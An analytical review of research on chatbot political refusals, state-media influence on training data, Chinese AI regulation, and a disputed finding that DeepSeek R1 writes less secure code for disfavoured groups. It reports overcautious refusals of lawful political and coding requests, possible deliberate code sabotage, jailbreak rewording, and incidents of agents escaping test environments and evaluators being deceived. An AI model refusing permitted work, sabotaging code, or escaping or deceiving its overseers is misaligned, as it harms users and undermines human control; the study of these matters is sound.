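The Oversight Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions. The models were more likely to advise against joining a protest if the government was restrictive, and often mentioned the danger to the protester. These warnings may arise because developers train models to keep users safe, and a protester in Bangkok can go to prison. But a person who wants to protest outside an embassy in Australia faces much less danger, and the refusal still makes that protest harder.

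Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their averages imply that the four American models refused roughly 44% of requests to organise people in China, but almost none of the requests to organise people elsewhere or to write something alone. Asking for help with organising raised the American models' refusal rate by about 22 percentage points when the user opposed the government and by 7 when the user supported it. In the Chinese models, the effect was slightly larger for supporters. The American pattern is what one would expect from a developer worried about users getting into trouble, while the Chinese pattern is closer to a general objection to independent organising.

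American companies can also change their models' political refusals without telling anyone. Dai and colleagues repeatedly tested models on the same Wikipedia pages in 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills.

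OpenAI had announced no change on either subject, and the timing may be a coincidence. Few pages were involved, and chance affects whether a model refuses. GPT-4.1 had never refused a page about anti-abortion movements in the regular checks, but when Dai and colleagues repeated the request 100 times, it refused 75 times. Testing each question once can therefore be misleading, though many audits only have the resources for a single test.

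### State media in training data

A government can influence a foreign model without making it refuse anything, because developers train their models on text from the web and some states publish large amounts of their own text there. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026).

Researchers took about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had either scripted or selected for an official study app, and searched for long passages from them in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents contained such passages, which is 1.64% of the Chinese collection and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the country's leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from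 3% to 24%.

A developer could not easily remove this material because other websites had copied it. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases from Chinese state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and asked it to complete them. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases accurately enough to count as memorised, a share at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included Chinese state media.

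To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 on more of it. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model almost 80% of the time gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese news and web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

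This is the only study discussed here that changed how a model was made and then measured the result, so it establishes a cause, at least for that model. But Llama 2 was small and was trained on little Chinese text. The same articles might have much less effect if a developer mixed them into trillions of words from other sources.

Commercial models do show the slant that this explanation predicts. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine people compare them without knowing which language each question had been asked in. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

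The last study covered 37 other countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. In countries with little press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the local language. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. Waight and colleagues have since obtained similar results with newer models.

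The same training data may encourage both favourable answers and refusals. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, but not when they wrote in traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The models' developers had no Chinese regulator to satisfy, so censored text in the training data is a more likely explanation.

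All of this can happen without governments planning it. ABC News reported that the *Nature* study found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots. Governments may try now that they know it can work, and some may have started. Quelle and colleagues cite suspicions about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, possibly to get them into AI training data.

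### Why the tests don't prove that regulation caused the refusals

The tests are consistent with the idea that Chinese models refuse political requests because Chinese rules require it, but none of them proves it. All Chinese developers work under the same rules, and they also share a language, a censored web, a pool of engineers and many of the same customers. With only four Chinese models in each of the main comparisons, researchers can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of these other factors.

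Pan and Xu came closest to testing the rules' effect, by comparing models released before and after the rules took effect in August 2023. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before then and refused only 10% of the questions in Chinese. The three Chinese models released afterwards refused between 32% and 60%, while the American models' refusal rates hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but it depends on a single early model, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

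Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that varied the requests but not the laws the models were subject to. It showed that naming Guangzhou instead of Lyon makes a model refuse, but not why. The American models also reacted to Chinese place names, though no Chinese law required them to. Naming China raised their refusal rate by about 23 percentage points, compared with 62 for the Chinese models. If whatever caused the American reaction affects Chinese models equally strongly, it would account for more than a third of the Chinese models' increase, and regulation could explain at most the other 39 points.

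GLM-5.2 is the opposite case. Its developer, Z.ai, is subject to the rules, but the model wrote nearly all the posts critical of China. Z.ai may rely on filters in its own service, which a test through another company would miss, or it may have focused its compliance efforts on Chinese-language answers. Either way, the same rules can produce very different behavior in the models that foreigners use.

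The best evidence that regulation causes refusals comes from outside the tests. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese internet regulator's account of its 2025 enforcement campaign. The regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies, including 360, had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. A regulator has reasons to exaggerate its success, and this one published no refusal rates from before and after the campaign. But the account shows that officials demanded political controls and companies claimed to have supplied them, so regulation is a likely cause of many refusals, though nobody has measured how many.

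Measuring the effect of regulation would require comparing cases that differ in little else. A company could let researchers test the same model before and after its registration review, or test the versions it offers in China and abroad. Researchers could also compare a model's early weights, its final weights and the company's public service to see at which stage refusals appear. If most appeared only in the service for users in China, differences in training data could not be the main explanation.

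## Whether control over speech shows anything about control over danger

Censoring a chatbot's political speech and preventing it from helping people do dangerous things are different kinds of control. Two opposite inferences about dangerous AI from China's chatbot censorship depend on treating them as one, though few people state either openly. The first is that a state that censors its chatbots cares only about its own power and will neglect other dangers. The second is that a state that can stop a model from discussing Tiananmen Square can also stop it from helping someone build a weapon.

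Political control restricts lawful speech and activity. Safety control restricts a model's help with serious harm, such as hacking or biological weapons, and what the model does on its own, such as breaking out of a test. Developers can use the same methods for both, but a model can have strict political controls and weak safety controls, or the reverse.

### Where real models fall

In the table, a model is strict on politics if it often declines lawful political requests, and strict on danger if it refuses most of the openly harmful requests it gets.

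| | Strict on danger | Lax on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strict on politics | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 |
| Lax on politics | GLM-5.2 | Ministral 14B |

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 avoid many subjects that are sensitive in China but have weak safeguards against hacking requests. GLM-5.2's developer answers to the same regulator, yet in English tests the model readily criticised China and refused most openly malicious hacking requests. It did help with hacking when the user gave no motive, so whether its safeguards count as weak depends on whether a model should refuse those requests too.

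Claude Opus 5 often declined to write even harmless political posts, though no government required it to. It repeated 13% of the state propaganda claims that Quelle and colleagues gave it. Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, repeated or exaggerated 91% of them. How Ministral compares is less certain because the evidence comes from this one test, and propaganda is only one kind of danger.

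Five models are too few to show how often strictness about speech and strictness about danger go together, but they do show that neither guarantees nor rules out the other. A developer's models can also become more or less strict from one version to the next. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a researcher asked GLM-4.5, an earlier model from the developer of GLM-5.2, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The model named none and described the government's work to preserve Uyghur culture.

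Political refusals and safety refusals can also have different triggers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however the researchers framed them, even a plain question about what happened there. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused more as the requests became more extreme. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) observed that Chinese models' political refusals resemble refusals of harmful instructions. Both findings make sense if developers use the same training method to teach models to refuse different things.

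A list of forbidden subjects works well for censoring discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but poorly for preventing hacking, because criminals and security teams need the same tools. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that after OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the company investigated with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models were less useful.

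Some dangers don't involve answering questions. In August, Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Checking its answers about Taiwan would not have revealed this ability.

### Whether content rules could carry safety tests

The transfer hypothesis is that China can later use its system for controlling political speech to regulate AI safety. Developers there already have to test a public chatbot and submit the results before launch, so officials could add questions about weapons to those tests without creating a new system.

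*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces those regulations back to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were choosing what people read. The regulation that followed in 2021 created a registry of algorithms, which the government used again in its rules for synthetic media and chatbots. Sheehan calls such reusable tools "regulatory scaffolding".

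The 2021 regulation began as information control but also came to serve other aims. Officials added protections for workers after academics and journalists showed that delivery companies' algorithms created dangerous working conditions for couriers. The authorities had tolerated this public criticism.

Official guidance has come to cover safety in a similar way. The 2024 version of China's AI safety framework warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 version advised developers to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Chinese companies already screen training data for political content, so they have experience with this technique.

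In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, raises concerns that Western safety researchers share. It describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, disable shutdown scripts or break out of a test and into real systems, and it warns that AI might improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

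Such guidance can become a technical standard quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after the first framework. Ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. But China still has no known requirement that a model pass a test for weapons risks or loss of control before launch.

Registration would also be an awkward place for such a test because it applies to public services, while a model can cause harm during training, testing or use inside a company. Officials would need new skills too, since someone who can judge an answer about Taiwan may not be able to judge one about virology. Sheehan expected the internet regulator's leading role to become less secure as regulation moved beyond online content, its main area of expertise.

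### Whether political work crowds out safety work

The crowding-out hypothesis is that political compliance uses up staff, money and attention that would otherwise go to preventing serious harm. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a company can do a lot of official "AI safety" work without testing for any catastrophic risk. Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls as a risk to *anquan*.

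Companies must update their bank of test questions every month, and political content comes first among the risks it covers. China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped write, and found that they treated human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standard.

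A newer project has similar priorities. In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists the benchmark's six areas as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which is useful against many dangers, but none of the six areas specifically covers weapons or loss of control.

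The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

None of this proves that political work displaces safety work. A company that no longer had to write questions about Taiwan might spend the time making its chatbot faster rather than safer. To measure displacement, researchers would need to know how developers divide their staff and budgets, and how that division changes as political requirements grow or shrink. No developer is known to have published such figures. GLM-5.2 also improved on DeepSeek's earlier safeguards while the political rules remained in force.

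Some of the work of controlling speech could also help control danger. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues used a program to reword English-language requests for help with political abuses that Chinese models had refused. The models then complied with 74.5% of them. If regulators required models to keep refusing such political requests even when reworded, developers would have to learn to resist jailbreaks, and could use the same methods against hackers. The high success rate suggests that regulators haven't required this so far.

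### Whether political training damages other behaviour

The side-effect hypothesis is that training a model to follow a political line makes it worse at unrelated tasks. Its main support is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published in November 2025.

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added a few irrelevant words about who the code was for, such as a financial institution "based in Tibet". CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the prompt, including one with nothing added, and ran every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 answers. It ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's own service could affect the result. Another AI model then judged how secure the code was. On 85 answers that a person also scored, that model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable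 code.

CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when nothing was added to the prompt. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but CrowdStrike didn't publish those rates.

The Washington Post had reported other figures from the research two months earlier, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes them. The table combines both sets of figures.

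| Whom the code was for | Answers with vulnerable code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | Slashdot |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| An industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | Slashdot |

CrowdStrike calls the change from 19% to 27.2% an increase of almost 50%. But R1 seems to have written worse code for industrial control systems wherever they were. If 22.8% is the right baseline, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad example.

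The largest increase involved Islamic State, which almost all governments condemn. This result fits a general association between disapproved groups and bad behaviour at least as well as it fits Chinese censorship.

CrowdStrike proposes an explanation of this kind. It thinks political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something negative, and that DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) describes a related effect, in which models expressed sympathy for Nazis after training on insecure code. CrowdStrike's explanation is the reverse, with political training affecting code, but the company says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

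The Post's report raised other possibilities. DeepSeek might be sabotaging disfavoured groups on government orders, or the model might have been trained on poorer code written in regions such as Tibet. The model might also infer, without instruction, that a rebellious region should get flawed code.

Irrelevant details of any kind might also make a model's code less secure. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested a similar idea by asking six models to write code for particular industries, such as nuclear power or banking. Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for an industry, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that any extra context makes code less secure. But R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts, and none of the prompts mentioned a politically sensitive group,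 so the study doesn't test CrowdStrike's claim directly.

An attempt to directly replicate CrowdStrike's result failed. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz describes trying several approaches with a colleague, including a prompt about a company that existed to promote Falun Gong. They cautioned that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

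In one experiment, R1 wrote vulnerable code 85% of the time even without a political trigger, so a trigger could not have raised the rate much. The scanners in *SecDrift*, by contrast, flagged only 1.8% of R1's programs. The measured rate for R1 ranges from about 2% to 85%, depending on the tasks and on what counts as a flaw. An effect of a few percentage points is hard to trust until someone replicates it with the same tasks and judge.

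R1's refusals are firmer evidence. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. Political training can probably stop a model from doing a harmless programming task, then, but nobody has established that it makes the model's code less secure.

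Perplexity retrained a version of R1 to discuss subjects that China censors, and testing it could help show whether political training causes the flaws. If it does, mentioning Tibet might have less effect on that version. The test would also matter outside China, because private owners can impose views on a model too. Uren cites Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced answers asserting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

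### What content control does establish

China's control over political speech in chatbots shows that the state can make developers change their models. Companies submit to its tests because officials can keep a chatbot off the market, which makes the companies accountable to the state. A government with that power could probably make a company test for biological weapons risks or postpone a release.

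Having the power doesn't determine how the state will use it. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. These statements make it more likely that Beijing will demand protection against dangers to China, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would hold back a Chinese model that endangered people elsewhere. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China still gave development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

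Safety is also harder to inspect than speech. An official can read a chatbot's answer about 1989 and immediately know whether the Party would accept it. A model that hides its abilities during a test may give acceptable answers, so officials would need technical specialists and access to the model's development. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing hasn't proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent monitors inside AI companies.
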